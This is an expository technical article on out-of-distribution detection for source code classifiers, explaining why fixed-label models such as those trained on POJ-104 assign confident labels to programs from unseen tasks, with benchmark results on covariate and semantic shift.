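# Out-of-distribution detection for source code models: why classifiers with fixed label sets answer confidently on unseen programs

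## How a code classifier turns a program into a label, and why it always gives one

A source code classifier takes a program as input and returns one label from a fixed list. The label may identify the task the program solves, suggest a name for a function, or mark the code as safe or vulnerable. Most classifiers are neural networks, whose output depends on many numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training on examples with known labels. Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify programs that come from a different source than those examples, especially programs to which none of the labels applies. It is needed because the classifier is designed to always return a label, even when none is correct.

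The usual small example is POJ-104, a collection of 52,000 programs with an average length of 36 lines. Mou, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks over Tree Structures for Programming Language Processing*, took the programs from an online judge, a teaching website that sets programming exercises and marks students' submissions by running them. They drew exactly 500 submissions at random for each of 104 exercises and labelled each program with its exercise's ID, so the label set is the 104 IDs. Researchers still use the collection, and Nichols, Parasyris and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Code*, used it to test a language model coupled to a network that processes programs as graphs.

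A label in POJ-104 records little more than which exercise a student was answering. *CodeNet* (Puri, Kung and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a far larger collection, lists defects in POJ-104. The programs are a mixture of C and C++, although papers often describe them as C. The judge's verdicts are missing, so the data do not show whether a submission was correct. Exercises 26 and 62 are identical, so a program that solves them has two equally good labels, but the scoring counts one of them as a mistake. CodeNet draws on two other judge websites and holds 4,053 problems, so POJ-104's 104 exercises cover a small part of what people submit to such sites, and even less of software in general.

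### From text to label

Suppose a student submits a program that reads ten integers and prints the largest, using the line `if (x > max) max = x;`. A neural network computes with numbers, so the program's text must first be converted into numbers.

One way to represent a program is as tokens, the smallest units of a programming language. The line above has ten, counting brackets and the semicolon. In the simplest version that Puri and colleagues tried, the input is a vector of how often each operator and keyword occurs. This leaves out identifiers such as `x` and `max`, as well as the order of the tokens. The classifier still reached 68% accuracy on a benchmark of 1,000 C++ exercises, where random guessing would give 0.1%. Keeping the same tokens in order raised accuracy to 94%.

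The other route uses the program's syntax tree. A parser, the part of a compiler that works out the grammatical structure of the code, turns the example line into an "if" node with two branches, one for the comparison and one for the assignment, with the variables below them. Mou and colleagues fed such trees to their network. Their parser distinguishes only 44 kinds of node, so `x` and `max` both become "ID", and the information in the names is lost. The network represents each kind of node by a vector of 30 numbers. A window two levels deep slides over the tree, and at every position 600 feature detectors each compute one number from the nodes inside the window. The network keeps only each detector's largest value in the tree, so a program of any length becomes 600 numbers. One more layer turns these into a final vector of the same length, called the embedding. The part of the network that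 produces the embedding is the encoder.

What remains is arithmetic. For each of the 104 classes the network holds 600 weights and one offset. It multiplies the embedding by the weights, number by number, adds up the products and the offset, and obtains one raw number for the class, the logit. If **h** is the embedding, the logit of class k is

zₖ = **w**ₖ · **h** + bₖ

Logits can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into numbers that look like probabilities:

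pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₄))

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the 104 values sum to one. The decision rule then returns the class with the largest pₖ, and that value is the confidence. A larger logit always gives a larger exponential, so softmax determines the confidence but doesn't change which class is chosen.

Code classifiers use a variety of encoders, but their final steps are much the same. In *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, Bui (2021) trained four kinds of encoder on POJ-104, with accuracies from 84.6% for a recurrent network that processes tokens in sequence to 97.2% for TreeCaps, a network that processes trees. Puri and colleagues reached 98.4% with C-BERT, a language model first trained on 10,000 C projects from GitHub.

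Many other tasks work the same way. Malware classification assigns a malicious program to one of a list of known families, and Bui counts patch identification and bug triage as tasks of the same kind. Defect detection has only two labels. Nichols and colleagues used a suite of about 100,000 C++ samples, each in a version with a security flaw and a version without, and the model had to label each version as flawed or not.

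Method naming shows the mould at its largest. Alon and colleagues, in *code2vec* (2018), trained a network on more than 14 million methods, the functions of object-oriented programs, to predict a method's name from its body. Every distinct name in the training data became a class. *Towards Demystifying Dimensions of Source Code Embeddings* (2020) gives a small instance, a function that exchanges the values of two integers through a temporary variable, to which the model gives the name "swap" with a confidence of 95.47%. (Under the ordinary rules of C or Java the function exchanges only its own copies of the two integers, and the code that calls it would notice no difference. "Swap" is what a programmer would probably call it all the same.)

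Alon and colleagues listed the "closed labels vocabulary" among the limits of their model. The model can return only names that occurred in exactly that form in training, so for a method called `findUserInfoByUserIdAndKey` it will usually predict `findUserInfo` at best. Some systems avoid this by having a network compose the name piece by piece, but method naming then becomes text generation rather than classification.

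### Training and testing

The weights start out largely arbitrary, and training makes the logits informative. Mou and colleagues randomly split their 52,000 programs 3:1:1. They used 31,200 to adjust the weights and 10,400 for validation, which means choosing settings such as the size of the network, and they held back the other 10,400 for the test.

The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss. For a single program it is

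loss = −ln p(true class)

so only the probability of the correct label enters directly. If the network gives the correct class 0.9994, the loss is 0.0006. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 1/104, the value of a blind guess, it is 4.64. After each small batch of programs the procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, a paper on image classifiers, worked out what such a step amounts to. It pushes the logit of the correct class up and the logits of all the others down, with the most force on those wrong classes that currently hold the most probability.

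Every term in this loss comes from a program whose correct class is on the list. The training data contain no programs from a 105th exercise, so the loss doesn't measure the network's output for them. The network still computes logits for such a program, but it uses weights tuned only on the 104 listed exercises.

The usual test does not fill this gap. The 94.0% accuracy that Mou and colleagues report is the share of correct labels among held-out programs that other students wrote for the same 104 exercises. The classifier was not trained on these programs, but it was trained on hundreds of answers to each exercise. *How could Neural Networks understand Programs?* (2021) splits POJ-104 differently for two tasks. For classification, it splits the programs 3:1:1, as in the original work. For clone detection, which tests whether two programs do the same thing, it splits the exercises, with 64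 for training, 16 for validation and 24 for testing. A clone detector can handle new exercises because comparing two programs does not require naming what they have in common. A classifier with 64 outputs would mislabel every program from the 24 test exercises, because it has no label for them. The accuracies above, from 84.6% to 98.4%, all come from splits by program, so they do not measure how a classifier handles a program from outside its list.

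### Why a label always comes out

When the POJ-104 classifier receives a program that solves none of the 104 exercises, such as one that parses a web address, the encoder produces 600 numbers, as it does for any program. The last layer turns them into 104 logits, and softmax turns those into 104 positive values that sum to one. A finite list always has a largest value, so the decision rule always has a class to return. If two values tie for largest, the software takes one of them, usually the first. No step checks whether the program belongs to any of the classes, and none of the 104 outputs stands for "none of these".

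In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) argue that an image classifier with a fixed set of classes must assign every input to one of them. They blame softmax in particular, because it makes the probabilities of the known classes sum to one and leaves none for anything else. Bui makes the same point about POJ-104, where a deployed model must assign any program it receives to one of the 104 classes. Bendale and Boult object to the obvious remedy of adding an "other" output because nobody can train on examples of everything unknown.

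Classifiers that work on syntax trees are a small exception, because they can't label code that doesn't parse. Puri and colleagues note that even in POJ-104, the mixture of C and C++ leads to parsing errors. But parsing only checks syntax, so a web-address parser written in correct C still gets a label.

In *CodeS*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) measured how classifiers behave when whole exercises are missing from the label set. They took three collections of programs submitted to online judge websites, trained on most of the exercises in each and held out the rest. The figures are for a network that reads tokens in sequence.

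| Collection | Exercises in training | Exercises kept back | Accuracy on known exercises | Accuracy on kept-back exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python75 | 65 | 10 | 96.95% | 0.00% |
| Java250-S | 200 | 50 | 87.89% | 0.00% |
| Python800-S | 640 | 160 | 82.50% | 0.00% |

The zeros follow from the set-up. The correct answer was not among the outputs, so a better network would have scored zero too. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane and "has no hope of reaching a correct label". The size of the experiment still gives some idea of the practical problem, since the classifiers labeled all 73,000 programs in the held-out test sets and got every one wrong.

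This affects how one should read the softmax values. They look like the probability that the program belongs to class k. What the network computes is at best the probability that it belongs to class k *given that it belongs to one of the 104*. To get from the second to the first, one has to multiply by the probability that the program belongs to the list at all:

P(class k) = P(class k, given that some class on the list applies) × P(some class on the list applies)

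The classifier estimates only the first factor. This does no harm in a test on held-out POJ-104 programs, because every program solves one of the known exercises and the second factor is therefore one. After deployment, the second factor can be anywhere from zero to one. If half of the programs that reach the classifier with a confidence of 0.967 come from other exercises, the chance that the label is right is at most about 0.48, even if the classifier estimates the first factor perfectly. For the web-address parser, the second factor is zero, so the label cannot be right, however high the confidence.

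### An example with 104 classes

An example with invented logits shows how little of this is visible in the output. Suppose a program from one of the known exercises has a logit of 12 for the correct class and 0 for each of the other 103. Since e^12 is about 162,755 and e^0 is 1, the confidence is 162,755 / (162,755 + 103), or 0.9994. Now suppose the web-address parser has a top logit of 8 and 0 for each of the other 103 classes. Since e^8 is about 2,981, the confidence is 2,981 / (2,981 + 103), or 0.967.

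The network's top logit is a third lower for the second program, but its confidence is about three percentage points lower. Both labels pass a confidence threshold of 0.95.

Part of the reason is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and this factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Adding 5 to each of the second program's logits gives 13 for the top class and 5 for the rest, and the confidence stays at 0.967. Subtracting 8 from each of the first program's logits also leaves its confidence unchanged.

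| Program | Top logit | Each of the other 103 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exercise | 12 | 0 | 0.9994 |
| Known exercise, 8 less on every logit | 4 | −8 | 0.9994 |
| Unseen exercise | 8 | 0 | 0.967 |
| Unseen exercise, 5 more on every logit | 13 | 5 | 0.967 |

When all the losing logits are equal, as they are here, the confidence depends on nothing but the gap g between the top logit and the rest:

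confidence = 1 / (1 + 103 × exp(−g))

A gap of 4.6 is enough for a confidence of one half, and a gap of 9.2 gives 0.99. The result no longer shows whether the logits as a whole were large or small, which might have carried some information about how familiar the program was. Liu and colleagues derived this for the general case and give a real example from a network trained to sort photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles. The network gave a confidence of 1.0 to one such photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, for which it had no class. The logits of the two images differed far more than that. Energy, a score that reflects the overall size of the logits, was −11.19 for the first and −7.11 for the second. The loss of information therefore occurs with real images as well as invented numbers, though a single pair can't establish how often.

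The steps above explain why a program always gets a label, but not why the confidence should be high. If all 104 logits are equal, softmax gives each class 1/104, a little under 0.01. The decision rule would still return a label, but anyone who checked the confidence would see that the label was unreliable. (This is harder to see with two classes, as in defect detection, because the confidence can never fall below one half.) The softmax formula allows a network to give nearly equal logits to every program outside its label set. When a network gives such a program a logit gap of 8 instead, the cause must lie in the embedding and in the weights that training produced.

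## What counts as an out-of-distribution program

The web-address parser is out of distribution for the POJ-104 classifier because none of the 104 labels applies to it. Some programs look much stranger than the parser but still have a correct label, such as a solution to a listed exercise with every variable renamed to a random string. People call both kinds of program "out of distribution", so the term is ambiguous unless the writer specifies the kind of difference.

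### Distributions over programs and labels

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that takes most of its examples from images, defines a data distribution as a joint probability P(X, Y), where X is an input and Y its label. For POJ-104, P(X, Y) is the probability that a student's submission drawn at random from the judge's archive is program X, written for exercise Y. Programs drawn this way are in-distribution (ID), and programs from any other source are out-of-distribution (OOD).

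Strictly speaking, "out-of-distribution" describes where a program comes from. A three-line program from another website could match a POJ-104 submission character for character. No detector could tell the two apart, but this does no harm because the same label is correct for both. A detector can only estimate how unusual a program would be among the training programs.

The joint probability splits into two factors:

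P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) is the distribution of programs the classifier receives, and P(Y | X) is the rule that labels them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. The programs look different, but each still has a correct label in the label set. In semantic shift, programs come from classes that were absent from training, so every label the classifier can give them is wrong.

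Yang and colleagues describe semantic shift as a change in P(Y), the frequencies of the labels, and require that the OOD data share no labels with the training data. They add the second condition because a change in P(Y) alone is too broad a criterion. If a school sets only exercise 12 for a week, P(Y) changes drastically although every submission still has a correct label. The second condition therefore mostly determines which programs count as OOD.

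The two shifts can occur separately or together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent and gives the example of a vision system that encounters a bicycle for the first time (semantic shift) or has to work at night (covariate shift). For programs, the shift is purely semantic when the same students solve a new exercise in their usual style. The web-address parser would show both shifts if a professional wrote it for a web server.

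Whether a program is out-of-distribution (OOD) also depends on what the model takes as input. *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) studies models that take a comment paired with code. For these models, a comment about sorting attached to a function that opens a file is OOD, even if the comment and the function are each ordinary on their own.

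### Rejecting a program or labelling it anyway

A classifier should reject a program from a new class (semantic shift), but it should still label a program that only looks different (covariate shift), because rejecting that program loses a label that might have been correct. When both kinds of shift occur, Yang and colleagues say a model should detect the semantic shift and be robust to the covariate shift. A detector that rejects whatever looks unfamiliar would not be robust to covariate shift.

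There are exceptions, such as medical imaging, where an operator may want the model to refuse any input that deviates from the training data, even if a correct label exists. Yang and colleagues allow for this with a second definition, which counts an input as OOD if the model "cannot or does not want to generalize" to it. What the model "cannot" generalize to depends on the label set, but the people who deploy it decide what it "does not want to" generalize to. Someone who runs a vulnerability scanner could reasonably send all code from unfamiliar projects to a human reviewer.

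### Five shifts in one benchmark

Besides the task shift, which withholds whole exercises from training, the CodeS benchmark contains four other kinds of shift. For its Python75 collection, Hu and colleagues gathered 200,462 accepted Python 3 submissions to 75 exercises on the contest site AtCoder. In those four shifts, all 75 exercises appear in training, with 732 programs each, and each exercise contributes 134 programs to the ID test and 134 to the OOD test. The accuracies below are for the same token-reading convolutional network as before.

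| Shift | OOD test programs | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | Chosen at random | 96.91% | 97.01% |
| Programmer | Submissions by people absent from training | 96.53% | 96.47% |
| Time | The newest submissions to each exercise | 97.51% | 92.64% |
| Token | Submissions with tokens that are rare for the exercise | 97.50% | 61.04% |
| Syntax tree | Submissions with the most unusual trees for the exercise | 96.98% | 71.17% |
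| Task | Submissions to 10 exercises absent from training | 96.95% | 0% by construction |

For the token shift, Hu and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in the answers to an exercise, then separated out the files that contained most or all occurrences of certain tokens. For the syntax-tree shift, they used the Robinson-Foulds distance to measure how differently each program's tree branches from the trees of the other programs for the same exercise. They chose the programs with the largest average distance as the OOD set.

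Only the task shift is semantic. The other four are covariate, and their effects range from no loss to a loss of more than a third of the accuracy. The type of shift alone doesn't predict the size of the loss. New programmers made no more difference on Python75 than a random split did, but they lowered the same network's accuracy by about ten points on Python800-S, a collection with 800 exercises. The syntax-tree shift had the reverse pattern, lowering accuracy by 26 points on Python75 and 0.12 points on Python800-S.

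The losses are also large because the test is deliberately severe. The token and syntax-tree shifts group the most unusual answers to each exercise together, whereas a deployed classifier would receive such programs mixed in with ordinary ones. The programmer and time shifts are closer to what happens after deployment.

### How far pre-training helps

Hu and colleagues also tested three pre-trained models. One was CodeBERT, which was pre-trained on code in six programming languages and the accompanying text, then trained further (fine-tuned) on the exercises. Under the token shift on Python75, its accuracy fell from 98.51% to 96.92%, while the convolutional network lost 36 points. Under the syntax-tree shift, CodeBERT's accuracy fell from 99.52% to 87.04%. On the newest submissions, it rose slightly. Hu and colleagues credit pre-training on diverse languages for this robustness. However,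 they didn't test the same network without pre-training, so its size and design may account for part of the advantage.

A later experiment limits this result considerably. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, fine-tuned CodeBERT on ordinary programs and then automatically rewrote the test programs using rules meant to leave their behaviour unchanged. The rules rename variables randomly, convert between `for` and `while` loops, spell out increments such as `x++`, and reverse the conditions of `if` statements. For example, `if (x > max) max = x;` might become `if (!(q7 > zk)) {} else { zk = q7; }`.

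| Collection | Accuracy on original programs | Accuracy on rewritten programs |
|---|---|---|
| POJ-104 | 98.51% | 50.97% |
| Java250 | 97.80% | 65.81% |
| Python800 | 98.92% | 63.26% |
| C++1400 | 89.63% | 39.92% |

Every rewritten program still had its correct label in the label set, but the model misclassified about half of them on POJ-104. The results most likely differ from those on CodeS because of where the programs come from. CodeS selects unusual programs that people wrote, and pre-training on a lot of human code prepares a model for those. The rewrites produce code that people rarely write, such as `zk = q7` in an `if` with an empty branch. Because He and colleagues applied the rewrites together, their classification results don't show how much renaming alone lowers accuracy.

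He and colleagues then continued CodeBERT's pre-training on rewritten Java and Python functions, so that versions of the same function would receive similar embeddings. This raised accuracy on the rewritten programs to 82.42% for Python800, but only to 53.67% for POJ-104. Across four models and four collections, the method recovered a median of 8.7% of the lost accuracy. The training and test rewrites came from the same family, so these figures may overstate the method's benefit. Each figure also comes from a single run.

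Studies of software security mostly find losses too, though their causes are harder to separate. A classifier with the labels "flawed" and "safe" has a correct label for every program, so moving it to new projects cannot produce a semantic shift. In *A Multi-Dataset Evaluation of Models for Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025), CodeBERT and a similar model, CodeT5, lost accuracy on datasets other than the one used for fine-tuning. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) reports generally poor transfer to a new benchmark, but one model scored higher across datasets (78.8%) than on held-out data from its own collection (58.3%). Unfamiliar code is a poor explanation for that result. Datasets also differ in difficulty and in how carefully they were labelled. If two datasets label the same code differently, the labelling rule P(Y | X) has changed, which is neither a covariate nor a semantic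 shift.

The effect of time is especially hard to isolate because other properties of the programs can change with it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) tested whether models could recognise code changes that fix security flaws. In its later test periods, more of the changes came from projects absent from training and fewer were linked to security advisories, so either difference could explain a decline in performance over time. CodeS avoids part of this problem by taking the same number of programs from each exercise, but its newest submissions may still come from different people than the older ones.

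### Five hard cases

Whether a program has a correct label depends on what the labels mean. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* treats the label as a function of the input's semantic attributes. The other attributes can vary without changing the label. For each example below, the question is which attributes determine the label.

Renaming the variables in a known program doesn't change what the program does, so its original label is still correct. This is a covariate shift, though for some classifiers the input doesn't change at all. For example, the tree-based network of Mou and colleagues represents every variable as "ID", so it receives the same tree before and after the renaming.

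**A program can solve a known task with a new algorithm.** Suppose all the training solutions to a sorting exercise use bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring numbers, and a student submits merge sort, which sorts two halves of the list and combines them. A classifier that labels programs by exercise still has the correct label for this one, but a classifier that labels them by sorting algorithm has no correct label if merge sort isn't in its label set, which makes the program a case of semantic shift.

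A program might perform two known tasks, such as printing the largest of ten integers and then reversing a word, where each task is an exercise on the list. If a label means "solves this exercise", neither label applies, because a judge would mark the extra output as wrong. If it means "contains a solution to this exercise", both labels are correct, but the classifier can return only one. The best-known formal treatment, *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013), offers little help because it assumes that no input belongs to two classes at once. Whoever wrote the label set has to decide which meaning the labels have.

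**The same task in another language.** The exercise is the same, so its label remains correct, although P(X) has changed about as much as it can. A classifier that relies on a C parser would fail on most Python programs before it computed any logits, while one that reads tokens would return a label. How well models cope varies a great deal:

- *Droid* (2025) trained classifiers to tell machine-written from human-written code. Those trained on C and C++ did reasonably well on C# and Java, which have similar syntax. On Python or JavaScript, models without training in that language tended to struggle.
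- *VulnLLM-R* (2025) tested a vulnerability detector on Java, which was absent from its training data. The model, which learned to reason before answering, reached an F1 score of 0.870, where 1 would mean that it found every flaw and raised no false alarms. A version without the reasoning training scored 0.727.

Comparisons between programming languages can be misleading if the programs in the new language are also easier or harder. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), which studies how to predict whether generated code is correct, controls for this by using the same problems in Python, C++ and Java.

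A known task with a bug is an ambiguous test of OOD detection, although *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* includes buggy code as one, because whether the program still has a correct label depends on what the labels mean. If a program for the largest of ten integers starts `max` at the first integer, changing `>` to `<` makes it print the smallest. A POJ-104 label records only which exercise the student was answering, so the old label is still correct. If the label means "solves this exercise", it no longer applies, and no other label does unless the list includes the smallest of ten integers. For a defect detector, the bug changes the correct label from "safe" to "flawed", and both are on its list.

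### Neighbouring problems

OOD generalisation means predicting correct labels under covariate shift, so the metric is accuracy. Four of the five shifts in CodeS test generalisation in this sense. OOD detection, as most researchers use the term, means identifying inputs to which no label applies, and only the task shift tests that.

An adversarial example is an input that someone altered to make a model fail. Yang and colleagues place such inputs under covariate shift because the correct label stays the same. Attacks on code models rename variables or insert code that never runs, much like the rewrites above, but the attacker searches for a name that changes the model's answer instead of picking one at random.

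Anomaly detection in logs uses different data, the events a program records as it runs, and the aim is to find runs that depart from normal behaviour. Yang and colleagues describe anomaly detection in general as treating all normal data as one group, with no need to sort them into classes. The web-address parser might run without a fault and leave a normal log, and a correctly labelled answer to a known exercise might crash.

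Open-set recognition is the problem most closely related to OOD detection. Scheirer and colleagues require a classifier to return either a known class or "unknown". Yang and colleagues consider this the same problem as detecting semantic shift in classification, but with different research conventions. Open-set researchers usually divide one dataset by class and discourage training on additional outliers, while OOD researchers usually take unknown inputs from another dataset. By these conventions, the task shift in CodeS is an open-set test. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) makes a different distinction, saying that open-set methods implicitly assume that unknown classes are fairly similar to the known ones.

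Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

Target classes are those the system should identify. The Python75 task shift has 65 training classes, the same 65 as targets and 75 classes in testing, so its openness is 1 − √(130/140), or 3.6%. Openness is 5.7% for the other two collections in CodeS. If a classifier for the 104 POJ-104 exercises also received answers to the 4,053 problems in CodeNet, and none of those problems matched its own exercises, openness would be 78%. Openness does not measure how similar the new exercises are or how often they appear. Still, it suggests that CodeS is milder than the conditions a classifier would face on an open website.

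They also define open space risk as the share of the region assigned to a class that lies in "open space", far from all training examples. A linear classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds with a flat boundary labels everything on one side "dog", so a raccoon can get that label even if it is far from any dog in the training data. Scheirer and colleagues added a second boundary beyond the known dogs, and adjusted both to balance errors on the training data against open space risk. The last layer of the POJ-104 classifier also draws flat boundaries, in the space of embeddings, but has no second boundary to limit how far a class's region extends.

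## Why the label comes with high confidence

The logit gap between two classes grows with an embedding's distance from the flat boundary between them. A classifier therefore labels an unseen program confidently whenever the program's embedding lies well inside some class's region. Researchers have proposed several compatible reasons why this happens often, but most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and some of the arguments rely on a premise that does not hold for programs.

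### Training keeps enlarging the logits

The training loss does not determine a classifier's output for unseen programs, so it can't by itself explain why the classifier labels them with high confidence. The explanation also depends on what training does to the logits of known programs.

The training programs are separable if some setting of the weights gives every program its largest logit on the correct class. In that case, doubling all the weights and offsets in the last layer doubles every logit and every gap between logits. The predicted labels stay the same, but the loss falls on every program. Larger multiples lower the loss further, and confidence approaches one without reaching it. No finite set of weights therefore minimises the loss, and further training can always lower it by enlarging the logits.

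Unseen programs pass through the same last layer. Suppose the top logit for one of them is 4.63 higher than the other 103 logits, which are all equal. The confidence is then one half. Doubling the layer's weights raises it to 0.990, and tripling them raises it to 0.9999, though neither change adds any information about the program.

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) trained one image classifier on ten classes and another on the same ten plus 80 more. The average size of the numbers in the embedding rose from 0.34 to 0.51. They attribute the rise to the cross-entropy loss, which requires a very high logit for the correct class to bring its probability close to one, but they did not test this. The arithmetic is consistent with their explanation, since 99% confidence requires the correct class's logit to be 6.8 higher than those of nine other classes with equal logits,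 and 9.1 higher if there are 89.

In practice the logits do not grow forever, because training stops and many researchers add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, call it well known that weight decay alone reduces overconfidence. But some overconfidence remains. They used weight decay for all their networks, and the one trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles still had an average confidence of 0.80 on pictures of house numbers.

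A proof about radial basis function networks limits how much of this confidence the cross-entropy loss can explain. In these networks, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink as the input gets farther from the training examples. Far from all of them, every logit is close to zero, so the confidence is close to one divided by the number of classes, even with the same loss. Larger weights increase the distance needed for this to happen, but only slowly. The loss therefore produces high confidence on unfamiliar inputs only in combination with a network whose logits don't shrink with distance.

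The premise of separability is plausible for POJ-104, because good classifiers label up to 98% of held-out programs correctly. The premise is harder to judge for vulnerability detection. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) fine-tuned seven models on Devign, a collection of 27,318 C functions labelled "vulnerable" or "clean". The best model reached a test accuracy of 64.3%, but this doesn't rule out separability, since a large network can memorise its training set and still fail on new functions.

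### Confidence far from the training data

In the best-known theoretical result, Hein and colleagues prove that scaling almost any input to a ReLU network far enough drives the network's confidence to one. A ReLU is a unit that returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

The proof is short. As long as the same ReLUs stay active, the network computes a linear function plus a constant, so its logits are

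z(x) = Vx + a

with one row **v**ₖ of the matrix V for each class. This divides the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it. Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α. The point αx moves outwards along a straight line, and it cannot return to a convex region that it has left. After a finite number of crossings it must stay in one region for good. There, the gap between class k and a rival l is

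zₖ(αx) − zₗ(αx) = α(**v**ₖ − **v**ₗ) · x + (aₖ − aₗ)

Let k be the class with the largest **v**ₖ · x. The first term then grows without limit for every rival, while the second stays fixed. The confidence is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap to each rival))

and every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence approaches one.

The theorem has several conditions:

- Every layer must be linear or piecewise linear. Fully connected, convolutional and residual layers qualify, as do the usual forms of pooling.
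- No two classes may have identical rows in the region where the line ends up. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.
- The input must not lie in one of the rare directions where two classes tie for the largest **v**ₖ · x.
- Inputs must be able to grow without bound.

The result doesn't assume the network has been trained, so it would hold even for random weights. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to soften confidence, doesn't prevent high confidence here because the gaps between them still grow without limit.

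Hein and colleagues checked the result on noise images, multiplying each by the smallest factor that produced a confidence of 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8.1 and 28.1 for three other networks. Most of the scaled images had pixel values above the permitted range, but after the researchers forced the values back into that range, at least 98.7% of the images received a confidence above 95%.

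Programs do not meet the last condition. A program is a finite sequence of tokens, and there is no such thing as a program multiplied by 28. The first layer of a typical network replaces each token with a vector from a fixed table. Up to a given length there are only finitely many programs, so one of them has the largest embedding. (A classifier that read raw token counts would come closer to the theorem, since pasting a program ten times over multiplies its counts by ten. Dividing the counts by the program's length removes even this.)

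Many code models, including CodeBERT and other Transformers, also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a vector's numbers from each of them and divides the results by their standard deviation. A vector of 600 numbers then has a length of √600, or about 24.5, whatever the program. Layer normalisation next applies a learned scale and offset, which are the same for every program. It isn't piecewise linear, so these models also fail the theorem's first condition. Bui nonetheless cites arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data as the weakness of softmax scores for code, without measuring how far away the unseen programs lay.

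The objection is sound as far as the theorem goes, but high confidence does not require the limit. With K classes and equal rivals, a confidence of 99% takes a logit lead of

ln(99 × (K − 1))

To guarantee a softmax confidence of 0.99, the top class's logit must lead every other logit by 4.6 for the two classes of defect detection, 9.2 for the 104 of POJ-104 and 11.1 for the 640 training exercises of Python800-S. An embedding of bounded length can easily produce such leads. Ignoring bias terms, the gap between two classes' logits is the length of the embedding times the length of the difference between the classes' weight vectors, times the cosine of the angle between the embedding and that difference. If the embedding has length 24.5 and the difference has length one, a cosine of 0.38 gives a gap of 9.3, just above the figure for POJ-104. Training has to produce gaps of this size on known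 programs, because a loss of 0.01 corresponds to a confidence of 0.99.

Bounded embeddings therefore allow high confidence, but it is still unclear why an unseen program's embedding would point towards one class. Distance from the training data probably doesn't explain this, even for images. The digit network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 0.82 on handwritten letters and 0.46 on noise, so it was more confident on the images that looked more familiar. Their network trained on animals and vehicles did not show this pattern. Its average confidence was 0.83 on noise and between 0.74 and 0.80 on photographs from other collections. Unseen exercises are more like the letters than the noise, because students write them with the same tokens and kinds of loops as the known exercises.

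### What the encoder leaves out

A network trained only to tell 104 exercises apart needs only the program properties that help distinguish them. Its encoder can discard the rest without increasing the loss. Feature collapse occurs when an encoder gives nearly the same embedding to inputs that differ in ways the training labels did not require it to preserve. If an unseen program has the same embedding as a known one, it also has the same logits and confidence, so no score computed from them can tell the two programs apart.

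In the extreme case, an unseen program and a known one give the classifier identical input, so no amount of training can separate them. Because Mou and colleagues leave names out of their trees, a program that prints a table of sines and one that prints a table of cosines can have identical trees. If only the sine table is on the list of exercises, the cosine program gets the label "sine table" with the same confidence as the sine program.

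The evidence on whether training causes similar losses again comes from images. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The embeddings of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, because the network didn't need a feature that separates cats from dogs to tell the three classes apart. A score based on the distance to the nearest class average ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random image from the known classes only 53.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

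One test measured how much information about novelty remained in the embeddings of larger networks. A linear classifier was trained to separate embeddings of known and unseen images, using labels that no real detector would have. On difficult datasets, it still could not separate the two groups completely. With the largest network, pre-trained on internet-scale data, its ranking was more than five percentage points short of perfect. The test may overstate how much information was lost, since a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find.

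Pre-training on code should weaken this cause for models such as CodeBERT, which start with features beyond those needed to tell the labels apart. But fine-tuning may not preserve those features, and nothing in it teaches the model to link them to low confidence.

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that detectors based on logits succeed mainly because a new input lacks familiar features, rather than because the network responds to anything new in it. Many learned features are positive when some pattern is present and zero otherwise. A new kind of object activates fewer of the features that support a known class, so its largest logit tends to be smaller.

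In one test, a network trained on six classes had about ten features with a value of at least one for an image from a known class, but only about six for an image from one of four unseen classes. In another test, blurring the object in each picture showed which features depended on it. The unseen image with the smallest top logit was then compared with the average for the class that the network chose. Its logit was about 7.5 lower, and 6.2 of this difference came from features that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the class.

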